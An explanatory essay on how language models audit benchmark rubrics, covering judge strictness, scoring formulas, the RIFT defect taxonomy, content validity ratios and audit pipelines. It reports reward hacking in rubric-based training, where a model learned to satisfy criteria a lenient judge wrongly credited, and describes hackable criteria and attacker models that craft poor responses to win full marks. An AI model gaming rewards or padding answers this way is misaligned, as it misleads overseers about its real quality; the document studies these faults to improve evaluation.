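# Using language models to audit evaluation criteria, and comparing how strict different evaluator models are

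## What are evaluation criteria, and why would anyone audit them?

An evaluation criterion is a written requirement that an answer either meets or does not meet. Developers of AI systems use criteria to score work that has no answer key, such as medical advice or the discussion of a moral dilemma. Experts list what a good response should contain, and somebody checks each response against the list. A rubric is such a list with a weight on every criterion. Checking thousands of responses by hand is slow and expensive, so a language model, which researchers call a judge, usually does it.

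Rubrics come from educational measurement, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026). Some rubrics yield one overall grade, and some grade several dimensions of quality separately. The most fine-grained are atomic rubrics, in which each criterion tests exactly one thing and the judge answers only whether the response meets it. Raters agree more easily on such questions. In *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models*, Metwally and McDuff (2025) at Google Research reported significantly higher agreement between raters with yes/no criteria than with rating scales.

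### How a rubric produces a score

*MoReBench* (2025) is a benchmark of moral reasoning with 1,000 scenarios and 23,018 criteria, created by 53 experts in moral philosophy. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). The model being tested responds to a scenario, and a judge model, OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b, decides yes or no whether the response meets each criterion.

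The simplest way to combine the verdicts is the formula that Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use. Let $w_j$ be the weight of criterion $j$, and let $c_j$ be 1 if the judge finds that the response meets it and 0 if not. Then

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The score is the weight the response earned divided by the weight it could have earned. This puts tasks with long and short rubrics on the same scale.

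In a scenario close to one in MoReBench, a friend has cooked an unappetising meal as a gesture of care, and the user asks whether to eat it anyway. An invented rubric for this scenario has three criteria. The response should treat the friend's effort as a reason to eat (weight 3), argue that praising the meal would be a lie (weight 2), and suggest something to say at the table (weight 1). The response being graded notes that the friend went to a lot of trouble, says that most friends prefer honesty in the end, and offers a tactful sentence, but it never calls praise a lie.

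| Criterion | Weight | Original judge | Stricter judge | Original judge, new honesty wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort as a reason | 3 | yes | no | yes |
| Honesty | 2 | no | no | yes |
| Something to say | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| **Score** | | 4/6 = 67% | 1/6 = 17% | 6/6 = 100% |

The stricter judge's verdict is that the response mentions the friend's trouble without treating it as a reason. This verdict alone lowers the score by 50 points. The last column uses the original judge but changes the honesty criterion to "considers what honesty requires", which the response meets. The response is the same throughout, but its score depends on its quality, the wording of the criteria and the strictness of the judge. Someone who sees only "67%" can't tell how much each contributed.

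When some criteria have negative weights, which mark faults, there is more than one way to calculate the score. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) gives credit for every fault that a response avoids and divides by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) subtracts a penalty for every fault that a response commits and divides by the sum of the positive weights alone, with a floor at zero. If the example also included a fault of weight −2, such as "insults the friend's cooking", a response that avoids it would score 6/8, or 75%, by the first method and still 67% by the second. A response that commits it would score 50% by the first method and 33% by the second. Percentages from two benchmarks may therefore differ even when the criteria and verdicts are identical.

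Similar but less extreme shifts occur in real evaluations. Rao and Callison-Burch scored three research assistants (systems that search the literature and write up what they find) on 65 questions with 931 criteria. OpenAI's system scored 0.620 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge and 0.771 with Gemini 3 Flash, on the same responses and criteria. Both judges ranked the three systems in the same order, but the gap between the top two was statistically significant only with Claude as judge.

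To isolate the effect of the criteria, *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) kept each judge's underlying model, prompts and settings fixed and changed only the rubric, using 1,147 pairs of responses. Judges picked the better response far more often with human-written criteria than with criteria that the models had written for themselves, with a gap in accuracy of 27%. Human-written criteria can also be flawed. According to *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026), 44% of MoReBench's criteria fail the benchmark's own requirement of generality, and rewriting them raised scores by 18.4 points on average.

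### Judges and auditors

If wording can change a score that much, someone should check the wording. The same kind of model that checks responses can also check criteria. A judge receives a response and a criterion and decides whether the response meets the criterion. An auditor checks the criterion itself against a standard, meaning the written rules for good criteria, and may also propose a rewrite. In the example, an auditor might flag "argues that praising the meal would be a lie" because it requires one particular line of argument, which many good responses would not take. "Evaluator model" covers both roles.

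When an auditor finds a criterion at fault, it raises a flag. Since the criterion is in fact either defective or sound, four outcomes are possible:

| | Criterion is defective | Criterion is sound |
|---|---|---|
| **Auditor flags it** | correct flag | false flag |
| **Auditor passes it** | missed defect | correct pass |

Missing a defect leaves the benchmark as faulty as it was, but flagging a sound criterion can make it worse, because the criterion is then rewritten, often into one that is easier to meet. In the example, the rise from 67% to 100% corrects the score if the honesty criterion was too narrow, but inflates it if a good answer really did need an argument about lying. The scores are the same in both cases, so a rise in scores after a rewrite is not evidence that the rewrite was right.

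Accuracy alone doesn't show how many defects an auditor finds or how many of its flags are false. Suppose 10 of 100 criteria are defective. An auditor that passes every criterion is right 90 times, but it is useless because it finds no defects. Another auditor finds 8 of the 10 defects and wrongly flags 9 of the 90 sound criteria. It is right 89 times, and more than half of its 17 flags are false.

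Judges also make errors in both directions, usually at different rates. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges with the majority vote of three frontier models, which they treat as a stronger reference than any single judge but not as the truth. On medical questions, GPT-OSS-120B credited a criterion that the panel rejected in 4.8% of its verdicts and denied one that the panel accepted in 3.2%. The smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B did so in 37.1% and 1.0%, respectively. It rarely denies credit that is due because it gives credit so freely. But strictness alone doesn't show how well a judge distinguishes met criteria from unmet ones, and measuring the two separately requires statistics that use all four outcomes.

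### Why agreement is not enough

The obvious way to check an evaluator model is to compare it with another. *Magis-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of magistrate-level legal tasks, compared how four judge models ranked the systems under test. Their concordance was 0.984, where 1 means identical rankings, and the paper takes this to suggest that the judges respond to genuine differences in quality. That may be true, but the judges could also agree this closely if they all favoured long answers. They could also differ greatly in strictness, since a ranking stays the same when one judge marks every system ten points lower.

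Agreement is strong evidence only if the judges err independently, and they do not. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges choose the better of two responses and compared the choices with trusted labels. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were right on 91 to 93% of the pairs in one dataset. Yet all three made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The paper also converts such overlap into a number of independent judges. For $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$,

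$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

Ten judges, built by giving each of five smaller models two prompts, had an average correlation of about 0.21 with one another, so together they provided about as much information as roughly 3.5 independent judges. On a second dataset, the three frontier judges were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time.

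A judge that would itself give a certain wrong answer marks that answer as correct when another model gives it. As a result, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found, judges inflate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves. In rubric scoring specifically, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that judges agreed with one another more than with the reference labels. These experiments tested judges, but the same models often serve as auditors, and there is no obvious reason why they would avoid these errors when auditing.

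Educational measurement has older terms for this problem, reliability and validity. Reliability is the consistency of scores when the procedure is repeated. Validity is whether the scores mean what their users take them to mean and suit the use. *Validity and Reliability* (2022), a teaching module from the Iowa Measurement Research Foundation (IMRF), stresses that agreement between scorers is only one kind of reliability and cannot substitute for the others. In its example of lost validity, a teacher allows eight minutes instead of twelve for a spelling test. The test itself is still good, but the scores no longer show how well the pupils spell.

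*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between steadiness and validity in language models that judge whether scientific claims go beyond their evidence. Some claims were edited only in style, so the verdict should have stayed the same. Others were made broader or more confident, and human annotators confirmed that the correct verdict had changed. At comparable settings, verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the style edits but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed them. Steady verdicts therefore can't be assumed to be valid in general, though this is a preprint about one property of one kind of text, and the figures may well differ elsewhere.

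A rubric score can be wrong even when every judge applies the criterion correctly. Suppose a criterion requires a response to argue that praising the meal would be a lie, and every judge correctly finds, on every run, that the response doesn't argue this. If the criterion should not have required that argument, the score is still wrong. Only examining the criterion, rather than the judges, can reveal this fault.

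### What depends on the criteria

A benchmark has construct validity if it measures the ability it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on benchmarks for language models, warns that when construct validity is weak, a high score may be irrelevant or misleading, which can misdirect research and policy.

Researchers now also use rubrics to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many responses, and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. Gunjal and colleagues used rubric-based judgements as the reward and obtained relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, over training with a judge's plain 1-to-10 ratings. Faults in a rubric can therefore affect what a model learns, as well as mislead people who read benchmark results.

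Mahmoud and colleagues observed this when they trained a model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They examined the criteria that this judge newly marked as satisfied. The share that all three reference judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Even with the stronger judge, frontier judges preferred the trained model only when they were given the rubric. Without it, they preferred the model from before training. The gains were mostly in completeness, while factual correctness and conciseness declined. A better judge cannot fix those declines, because the rubric does not cover them.

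Well-known benchmarks also have faults of this sort. SWE-bench Pro tests whether models can carry out realistic programming tasks. It uses test programs instead of a rubric, but each hidden test serves as a criterion that the submitted code either passes or fails. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended SWE-bench Pro as the successor to SWE-bench Verified. By July, OpenAI had withdrawn the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken.

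In the first stage of the audit, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, tests and models' attempts. In the second, AI agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decisions. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agent review identified 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers identified 249 (34.1%). Some tests required implementation details that the instructions never mentioned, so correct solutions failed. Other tests covered too little, so incomplete solutions passed. Some instructions omitted requirements or pointed towards the wrong behaviour. Because these faults push scores both up and down, no uniform correction would fix them.

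Neither review looked at the 445 tasks that the filter had let through, so the 30% estimate leaves out any defects the filter missed and may be too low. A commenter on *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports having audited the whole set and gives a lower figure of 15 to 24%, but this counts only tasks that cannot be solved because they are ambiguous or their tests are too specific.

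## What makes a criterion defective?

Anyone who calls a test too specific, as the critics of SWE-bench Pro did, assumes a rule about how specific a test may be. Auditors also rely on a standard when they call a criterion defective, so two auditors with different standards will flag different criteria.

The instructions that benchmark developers give their rubric writers are an obvious source of standards for criteria. For *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026), native speakers of Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic wrote rubrics for questions about dialect and culture. Each criterion had to be atomic, so writers split anything joined by "and". It also had to contain the facts needed to check it, so "mentions that the capital of Canada is Ottawa" is acceptable but "mentions the capital of Canada" is not. If several answers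 were right, the criterion had to list them so that a judge would never need to search. No two criteria could penalise the same error, and together they had to cover everything in a perfect response. MoReBench has a different requirement, that a criterion be general enough to reflect what most good responses include rather than one line of argument.

Holding writers to their own instructions is fair, but the instructions can be unwise. The annotator guidelines in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) include a rule of thumb that a model should fail about half of the criteria. A writer who follows it might add criteria that are hard to meet but unimportant, or drop an essential one because models already meet it.

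Benchmarks on different subjects share similar general rules for criteria. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark of Saudi dialect and culture, explains that criteria should be atomic so that a response can't be both right and wrong under the same one, and shouldn't overlap so that the total counts nothing twice. *PRBench* (2025), which covers law and finance, adds that criteria should be objective enough for most readers to agree on whether a given response meets them. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of research reports on everyday and professional questions, limits unavoidable matters of taste to optional aspects.

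The papers agree less on completeness. *PRBench* requires criteria that are collectively exhaustive. Zhang and colleagues wanted criteria to cover the core requirements of the instruction and expressly did not want an exhaustive checklist. Their annotators wrote between 2 and 10 criteria per task, while *LifeSearch* averages 19.8. The same omission could therefore be a defect under one standard and good practice under another.

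Researchers in educational measurement call this last issue content validity, meaning whether an instrument covers the content it claims to measure. They also have a way to quantify it, which the most detailed catalogue of rubric defects uses.

### The nine failure modes of RIFT

That catalogue comes from *RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026), most of whose authors work at the data company Snorkel AI. Three experts wrote critiques of rubrics without a preset list of categories. GPT-5.2 proposed categories from these critiques, and the experts revised them over four rounds and 85 rubrics, until new rubrics revealed no new faults. The first version of the paper had eight failure modes. The latest has nine, because it separates rigidity from misalignment, drops a mode for rubrics that barely distinguish good responses from bad, and adds one for badly chosen weights. The number of modes means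 little, since GPT-5.2 was prompted to aim for seven to ten categories and to merge when in doubt.

Applied to the scenario of the friend's unappetising meal, with invented criteria, the nine modes look like this:

| Failure mode | Defective | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | "Shows moral sensitivity" | "Describes how a refusal could hurt the friend" |
| Ungrounded verification | "Misstates Kant's view of lying" (a fault, with negative weight) | "Claims that Kant allowed harmless lies" (same weight) |
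| Non-atomicity | "Treats the friend's effort as a reason and suggests something to say" | Two criteria, one for each requirement |
| Missing criteria | No criterion checks for an answer to the user's question | Add "Answers whether to eat the meal, if only conditionally" |
| Misalignment | "Explains how to cook the dish properly" | "Suggests a way to spare the friend's feelings" |
| Rigidity | "Argues that praising the meal would be a lie" | "Considers what honesty requires" |
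| Redundancy | "Values the friend's effort" and "Appreciates the friend's work" | Keep one of them |
| Hackability | "Lists at least five considerations" | "Explains how two different considerations bear on the choice" |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Answering the question has weight 1, suggesting something to say has weight 3 | Swap the weights |

The three-criterion rubric used earlier for this scenario has one of these faults. The user asks whether to eat the meal, but none of the criteria checks for an answer.

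Several of the modes are easy to confuse, and Qi and colleagues give decision rules for telling them apart. The criterion "Totals are correct", applied to thirty invoices, is clear, but the verification is ungrounded because the grader doesn't have the correct totals. With "Clear and sufficiently detailed", the grader doesn't know what counts as clear, and an answer key wouldn't help. Such wording becomes acceptable once the rubric anchors it with examples, a measurable threshold or a rule, such as that an explanation is clear if it defines the term and gives one example.

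A criterion is misaligned if it measures something nobody asked for, as when a rubric awards points for five academic citations in a haiku. A criterion is rigid if its aim is right but it is too narrow. A rubric that insists on one particular software library for reading a data file, for instance, fails programs that do the job equally well by other means. Strictness is not a defect when the task requires it, for example when the user specifies the exact field names of the output.

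A criterion is redundant if deleting it would change only the distribution of points, not what the rubric measures. An essay rubric that gives five points each for clear writing, clarity of prose and being easy to understand awards fifteen points for one quality. Two criteria are not redundant merely because meeting one requires meeting the other. A program has to compile before it can pass its tests, but the two checks provide different information. This standard is more lenient than the rule in *PRBench* that a model should not lose points twice for the same mistake, since a program that doesn't compile fails both checks.

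A criterion is hackable if a response can earn top marks by inflating something superficial, such as length, headings or the number of items. A rubric that requires ten pros and ten cons, but doesn't require them to be relevant, encourages padding. Counting items is harmless if each one must also be distinct and useful.

The first version of the paper reports how often these faults occur, but counts rigidity and misalignment as one fault. The experts found this combined fault in 63% of human-written rubrics and 20% of model-generated ones. Subjective language (87% against 53%) and non-atomicity (60% against 26%) were more common in the generated rubrics. People apparently write more precise criteria than models do, but exclude good answers in doing so. The combined fault was the most common of the three in human-written rubrics, so auditors of those rubrics need to check for it most carefully,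 but it was also the one on which the three experts agreed least, with 80% agreement between pairs of annotators.

It is also unclear how much these faults affect the final scores. In two collections of generated rubrics, rubrics had slightly more failure modes when the judge using them contradicted human preferences (3.66 on average, against 3.15 for the rest), and the correlation was only 0.16. The 85 rubrics behind the taxonomy came from benchmarks of instruction following, coding, creative writing and research reports, but not moral reasoning, so a benchmark like MoReBench may have faults that the nine modes miss.

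### Is a criterion essential, and does its weight show it?

In 1975, C. H. Lawshe proposed a way to decide which items belong in a test or questionnaire. A panel of experts rates each item as essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. The content validity ratio then summarises the votes. Ayre and Scally (2014), in *Critical values for Lawshe's content validity ratio*, give it as

$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n_e - N/2}{N/2}$$

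where $N$ is the size of the panel and $n_e$ is the number of panellists who say "essential". If four of five say so, the ratio is (4 − 2.5)/2.5 = 0.6. It ranges from −1, when nobody considers the item essential, to +1, when everybody does, and is zero when the panel splits evenly.

A panel of five can reach a ratio of 0.6 by chance. If every panellist tossed a coin, at least four would say "essential" 19% of the time. Ayre and Scally calculated how many votes each size of panel needs to bring this probability to 5% or less. A panel of five has to be unanimous, a panel of ten needs nine votes, and a panel of forty needs only 26, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.30.

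Lawshe's ratio doesn't measure how well a criterion is worded. A panel may unanimously call "gives accurate advice" essential even though no judge could apply it consistently. The formula also treats "useful but not essential" the same as "not necessary". This suited Lawshe's purpose of deciding what to keep. But in a weighted rubric, a criterion with a low weight may be sound, and deleting it because its ratio is −1 would be a mistake.

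For rubrics, the ratio is more helpful as a check on the weights. Gunjal and colleagues require that factual correctness outweigh style, and more generally a criterion that matters more should have a higher weight. Suppose all five panellists call the criterion about the friend's effort essential (ratio 1), four say so of the suggestion for something to say (0.6), and one says so of the argument about lying (−0.6). The weights of these criteria were 3, 1 and 2, so the argument about lying has a higher weight than the suggestion, although fewer panellists consider it essential. A rank correlation between the weights and the ratios summarises such comparisons across a whole rubric. It is positive if the weights tend to rise with the ratios and negative if they tend to fall.

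Qi and colleagues applied this check to 60 rubrics written by human experts for professional assignments from the benchmark GDPval and technical tasks from Terminal-Bench. In 12 of them, every criterion received the same ratio, so there was no order to compare. In the other 48, the correlation averaged 0.195, so the weights followed the panel's view only loosely. The correlation was negative in 10 of those 48, where the weights tended to run opposite to the panel's view.

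However, GPT-5.5 simulated all five members of the panel, which included no human experts. For a review of emergency cardiac care, for example, the personas included a medical director, a cardiologist and a documentation auditor, each described in one line. The negative correlations show that GPT-5.5 and the rubric writers disagreed about what matters, and the writers may well have been right. Five personas of one model probably also share its blind spots, whereas the calculation by Ayre and Scally treats panellists as independent. The threshold for a "core" criterion is also low. Any ratio above zero is enough, which takes three of the five votes, and random voting would produce that half the time. The ten rubrics are good candidates for review by experts in the field, but the finding doesn't establish that a fifth of expert rubrics have bad weights.

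A simpler check needs no panel, only someone who can say what the task is mainly about. The auditor works out what a response would score if it failed the central requirement and met all the others. One of the paper's examples is a memo on whether to keep a project frozen. The defective rubric gives 5 points each for the correct filename, a certain error figure and clear headings, but only 1 point for the recommendation. A memo that fails only on the recommendation scores 15 of 16 points, or 94%. In the repaired version, the recommendation is worth 5 points, the figure 3 and the filename 1, so a memo with the same failure scores 4 of 9 points, or 44%.

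### Where the standards conflict

Fixing one defect in a criterion often introduces another. Loosening the rigid "argues that praising the meal would be a lie" to "mentions honesty" admits other good answers, but it also lets a response pass just by including the word. "Considers what honesty requires" is less rigid than the first version and harder to game than the second, but it is somewhat subjective, because judges will differ on how much thought counts as considering. Removing subjectivity can also create a defect. Replacing "sufficiently detailed" with "at least 300 words" makes a criterion easier to apply but also easier to game. Qi and colleagues accept a word count as an anchor for a vague term, yet they also list response length among the superficial measures that make a criterion hackable.

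Splitting a compound criterion changes the weights. Suppose a criterion with weight 3 requires two things, and the remaining criteria have a total weight of 3. A response that meets all the others but only half of the compound one scores 3/6, or 50%. If the auditor splits the criterion and gives both parts the original weight, the score becomes 6/9, or 67%, and the two parts now make up two-thirds of the rubric instead of half. If each part gets weight 1.5, the rubric keeps its balance, but the score rises to 4.5/6, or 75%, because the response now receives partial credit. That increase may be the purpose of the split, but dividing the weight equally assumes that both parts matter equally, which the original author never said. An auditor that proposes a split without weights leaves the most consequential decision unmade.

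The conflict between general and specific wording is older than language models. In *What's Wrong—and What's Right—with Rubrics*, a 1997 ASCD article for educators, the measurement scholar James Popham criticized both extremes. In his example of an overly specific task, students saw a picture of a vacuum bottle and named the materials that had to exist before such bottles could become common. The criteria for it were useless for teaching because they didn't help with the next task. At the other extreme, he mocked rubrics whose top level amounts to saying that really good responses are really good. He granted that detailed, constraining rules make raters agree more often, but advised teachers who had to choose between agreement and classroom usefulness to choose usefulness. Humphry and Heldsinger (2014) describe the choice between task-specific and generic rubrics as a continuing debate.

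Benchmarks have less reason to follow Popham's advice, because their rubrics usually score responses to a single task and comparable scores depend on consistent judging. A criterion can be specific to a task or to a particular answer, and only the second is a problem here. "Treats the friend's effort as a reason to eat" is useless for any other scenario, but many different answers can meet it. "Argues that praising the meal would be a lie" is just as tied to the task, and also to one particular answer. MoReBench's generality requirement concerns specificity to an answer. When a question has only one right answer, a criterion specific to the task is also specific to that answer, and the advice to write the answer into the criterion is sound. In open-ended tasks, the same advice can turn a legitimate requirement into a rigid one, because no list of acceptable answers is complete.

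### Why merging criteria looks like an improvement

The average relevance of a rubric's criteria to the task can be a misleading measure of the rubric's quality, because Qi and colleagues found that it goes up when criteria are merged. In an experiment where they deliberately added defects to sound rubrics, merging removed an average of 3.9 criteria per rubric and raised average relevance by a large margin (a standardised effect of 1.5). The more criteria they merged, the higher it rose.

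Merging two criteria can raise a rubric's average relevance rating because the merged criterion covers more of the task. Suppose a rater gives "treats the friend's effort as a reason" a relevance of 0.7 and "suggests something to say" 0.5, for an average of 0.6. A criterion that combines them might get 0.8, even though it adds nothing to the rubric. The merged rubric is also worse at scoring, because it gives no partial credit. If the separate criteria have weights of 3 and 1, a response that only treats the effort as a reason earns 3 of 4 points. Under a merged criterion with weight 4, it earns none, the same as a response that does neither.

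An audit that correctly splits compound criteria will therefore tend to lower average relevance, and a model trained to write rubrics with high average relevance will learn to write compound criteria. Qi and colleagues recommend reporting the number of criteria alongside the average. Readers can then at least see when a gain in relevance came with a shorter list.

### Which defects are visible in a single criterion?

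Subjective language, ungrounded verification and non-atomicity usually show in the wording of a single criterion. To detect misalignment and rigidity, an auditor also needs to see the task, because the same criterion can be right for one task and wrong for another. Missing criteria, redundancy and miscalibrated weighting are properties of the whole rubric. For example, two redundant criteria may each be flawless on their own. No auditor can detect these defects if it sees criteria one at a time.

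Whether a criterion is hackable can depend on the rest of the rubric. "Lists at least five considerations" looks hackable in isolation, but if other criteria check that the considerations are relevant and distinct, padding the list gains little. Qi and colleagues therefore judge hackability for the rubric as a whole, by whether a poor response could easily get full marks. Subjective terms can also be less of a problem than they seem if another part of the rubric defines them, but such a definition doesn't help if every criterion must be self-contained.

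Some audit prompts take account of this. The prompt in *APTER* (2026), a paper on training models with rubrics, gives the auditor the task and the full list of criteria. The auditor checks the criteria for overlap, then checks each one for internal defects, and finally sorts them into those to keep, modify or delete. None of these categories covers criteria that are missing from the list.

Even the task and the full rubric are not enough to check the generality requirement, because neither shows what most good responses include. An auditor has to estimate that from its own idea of a good response, unless it has a varied sample of good responses to compare.

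## How does a language model check a criterion and propose a rewrite?

An audit has six steps. Its designers choose what to show the auditor, turn the standard into questions, and collect a verdict and a reason for each criterion. The auditor or another model then rewrites the criteria that failed. A second model or a person reviews the rewrites, and the judge rescores old responses with the new wording.

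We can go through all six with an invented example. A doctor discovers that a colleague overlooked a test result, so a patient's cancer went unnoticed for four months. The doctor asks a model whether to tell the patient about the mistake. One criterion in the rubric has weight 3 and reads "Honestly and humanely explains the harm to the patient and how it changes the decision".

### What to show the auditor

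Some of this criterion's faults are clear from its wording. It could mean explaining the harm that the patient suffered, or explaining something to the patient. It also requires several things at once, and "honestly and humanely" has no clear test. Only an auditor who sees the task can tell that the patient faces two harms, the delay itself and the distress of hearing about it, and that the criterion doesn't specify which one. Sample responses may reveal another fault. Some good responses might argue that the patient has a right to know, whatever the harm, and they would fail because the criterion assumes that the harm changes the decision.

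Giving the auditor more material doesn't always help. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh et al., 2026) describes a system that writes and refines rubrics. In one experiment, a model compared responses with an expert's reference answer, and a second call turned the flaws it found into new criteria. These criteria tended to require details specific to that answer, which would penalise other correct ones. An auditor that sees only one exemplary response could make the same mistake, so it is safer to show it several different responses.

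For factual criteria, the auditor can also receive a list of facts. *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (Chen, Maiga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches medical sources and extracts individual facts from them. An auditing agent compares a draft rubric with these facts, adds what is missing and removes anything the facts don't support. Such a list could help the auditor check how a four-month delay affects a patient, but it can't settle whether the doctor should tell her.

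### From questions to verdicts

An auditor asked only "Is this a good criterion?" will apply its own standard. Asking about particular faults reduces this problem. Tkachenko and colleagues have their auditor ask three questions about every criterion, each with an example of a faulty criterion and a better version. Their prompt also lists criteria that the auditor should not flag, such as those about necessary safety warnings. Without such exceptions, an auditor that applies a rule literally will flag acceptable criteria.

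For the example, the auditor's report might look like this:

| Question | Finding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Does it have only one reading? | "The harm" could be the delay or the distress of hearing about it | fail |
| Does it test one thing? | A response can describe the harm without relating it to the decision | fail |
| Are its terms clear? | Nothing in the rubric defines "honestly" or "humanely" | fail |
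| Can different good answers meet it? | An answer based on the patient's right to know might not | uncertain |

The finding comes before the verdict because a language model writes its output in order. If it writes "fail" first, the explanation that follows may only justify that verdict. *KLEAR* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle in a system that turns existing Korean multiple-choice exam questions into harder ones that require the same knowledge. The system's auditor has to solve each new question before judging whether the proposed answer is correct. It doesn't see the reasoning of the model that wrote the question, so it can't be swayed by that reasoning.

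### Two rewrites, and what each loses

Two rewrites of the criterion about the patient seem reasonable:

- **Rewrite A** has two criteria with weight 1.5 each: "Describes a specific harm to the patient, from the late diagnosis or from hearing about it" and "Explains what bearing harm to the patient has on whether to tell her".
- **Rewrite B** has one criterion with weight 3: "Uses a specific harm to the patient as a reason for or against telling her".

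Rewrite A gives partial credit. It also accepts a response that considers the harm and concludes that the patient has a right to know regardless. Rewrite B would fail that response, but it guarantees that no response earns points for describing a harm and then ignoring it. The choice depends on whether describing the harm deserves credit by itself. Similarly, Tkachenko and colleagues' guide for writing criteria permits two requirements in one criterion if neither has value without the other, such as the longitude and latitude of a building.

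Both rewrites drop "honestly and humanely". The author may have wanted the response to avoid playing down the mistake, or to suggest a kind way of telling the patient. Each would need its own criterion, and the auditor can't know which the author meant. If a rewriter isn't given a list of what the criterion should keep, it can drop such requirements without anyone noticing.

Kim and colleagues told a model to generate new exam questions that required only the knowledge needed for the original question. When the model also received an explicit list of that knowledge, 1.9% of 108 new questions required other knowledge, compared with 20.4% without the list. Rewriting a criterion is a different task, but the result suggests that "keep the meaning" is a weak instruction unless the meaning is also written out.

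Rescoring old responses shows what a rewrite does in practice. Suppose three models answered the doctor, and the judge applies each version in turn:

| Old response (abridged) | Original | Rewrite A | Rewrite B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The delay let the tumour grow. She needs to know that to choose a treatment." | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| "The delay let the tumour grow, which is awful. Tell her, because hospital policy requires it." | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
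| "Weigh the harm to the patient honestly and humanely, and let it guide your decision." | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **1** | **1.5** | **1** |

Under the original wording, the judge failed the first response as too blunt to be humane and passed the third because it repeats the criterion's own words. Rewrite B reverses both verdicts but leaves the average at 1 point. A reviewer who compared only the averages would miss this, so reviewers need to look at the individual verdicts that changed.

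### Three ways to look for faults

KLEAR checks every item against a fixed list, and Rubricon looks for criteria that an evasive answer could pass. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to try to exploit the rubric and another to repair it. All three audit material that a model has just written, which is easier to discard than criteria that a benchmark's experts wrote.

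| | KLEAR | Rubricon | RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Material** | Multiple-choice questions | Rubrics | Rubrics |
| **What counts as a fault** | Failing any of eleven checks, or being too easy | Rewarding evasive or weak responses | Giving full marks to a poor response |
| **What follows** | One revision and a new audit | Deletion | A repair and two tests |
| **Who decides** | Human annotators | The program | A reviewing model |

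The first six checks in KLEAR test whether a question is valid, for example whether exactly one option is correct and whether the question has only one reading. The other five test whether answering the question requires the intended knowledge and reasoning, or whether a shortcut is enough. The auditor marks each check PASS, FAIL or UNCERTAIN and gives a reason. Kim and colleagues count UNCERTAIN as a failure.

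A question can pass all eleven checks and still be easy, so a weaker model, GPT-5-nano, also tries to answer it. The question fails if GPT-5-nano answers correctly. This makes sense for a test that is meant to be hard, though a weak model may also get a question wrong because the question is faulty. The same screen would harm a rubric by removing essential requirements just because most models already meet them.

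Rubricon's auditor checks whether a criterion only forbids something, rewards hedging, or rewards announcing a method instead of carrying it out. A response that does very little could pass a criterion with any of these faults. The criterion about the patient has the third fault, since a response could pass by saying "Weigh the harm to the patient honestly and humanely" without weighing that harm. Under the prompt, a rewrite must test execution, meaning what a correct response must do or produce, and be at least as specific as the original. Rewrite B meets both requirements.

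Tkachenko and colleagues combine this audit with a test based on sample responses, five from a strong model and three from a weak one. The judge checks every response three times against each criterion. The test uses the difference between the two pass rates,

$$e(c) = p_{\text{strong}}(c) - p_{\text{weak}}(c)$$

and the program deletes a criterion if the difference is below −0.10. Suppose the strong model's responses pass the criterion about the patient in 6 of 15 verdicts (40%) and the weak model's in 5 of 9 (56%), perhaps because the weak model repeats more of its phrases. The difference is −0.16, so the program deletes the criterion.

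With only three weak responses, the result can depend on one of them. If one passes instead of failing in all three runs, the difference falls by 0.33, more than three times the threshold. In the experiments comparing generated rubrics with experts' rubrics, GPT-5.1 wrote both the criteria and the strong responses, so the test may also favour whatever GPT-5.1 tends to do.

RubricArmor tries to produce a poor response that passes the rubric, rather than asking whether one could. An attacking model writes a response that is supposed to meet every criterion despite a serious defect. The attack succeeds if the judge gives the response full marks and another model confirms that the defect is there and makes the response substantially worse. For example, the response "Weigh the harm to the patient honestly and humanely" would be a successful attack if it also passed the rest of the rubric. A confirmed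 attack is more concrete evidence than a suspicion, but it can only reveal criteria that are too lenient, because a criterion that excludes good answers never helps a poor response pass.

### What happens to a flagged criterion

Kim and colleagues return a failed question to the model that wrote it, together with the auditor's reasons. If the question failed only because the weaker model answered it, they tell the model this and require it to remove the shortcut. They allow one revision, and the revised question goes through both the audit and the screen again.

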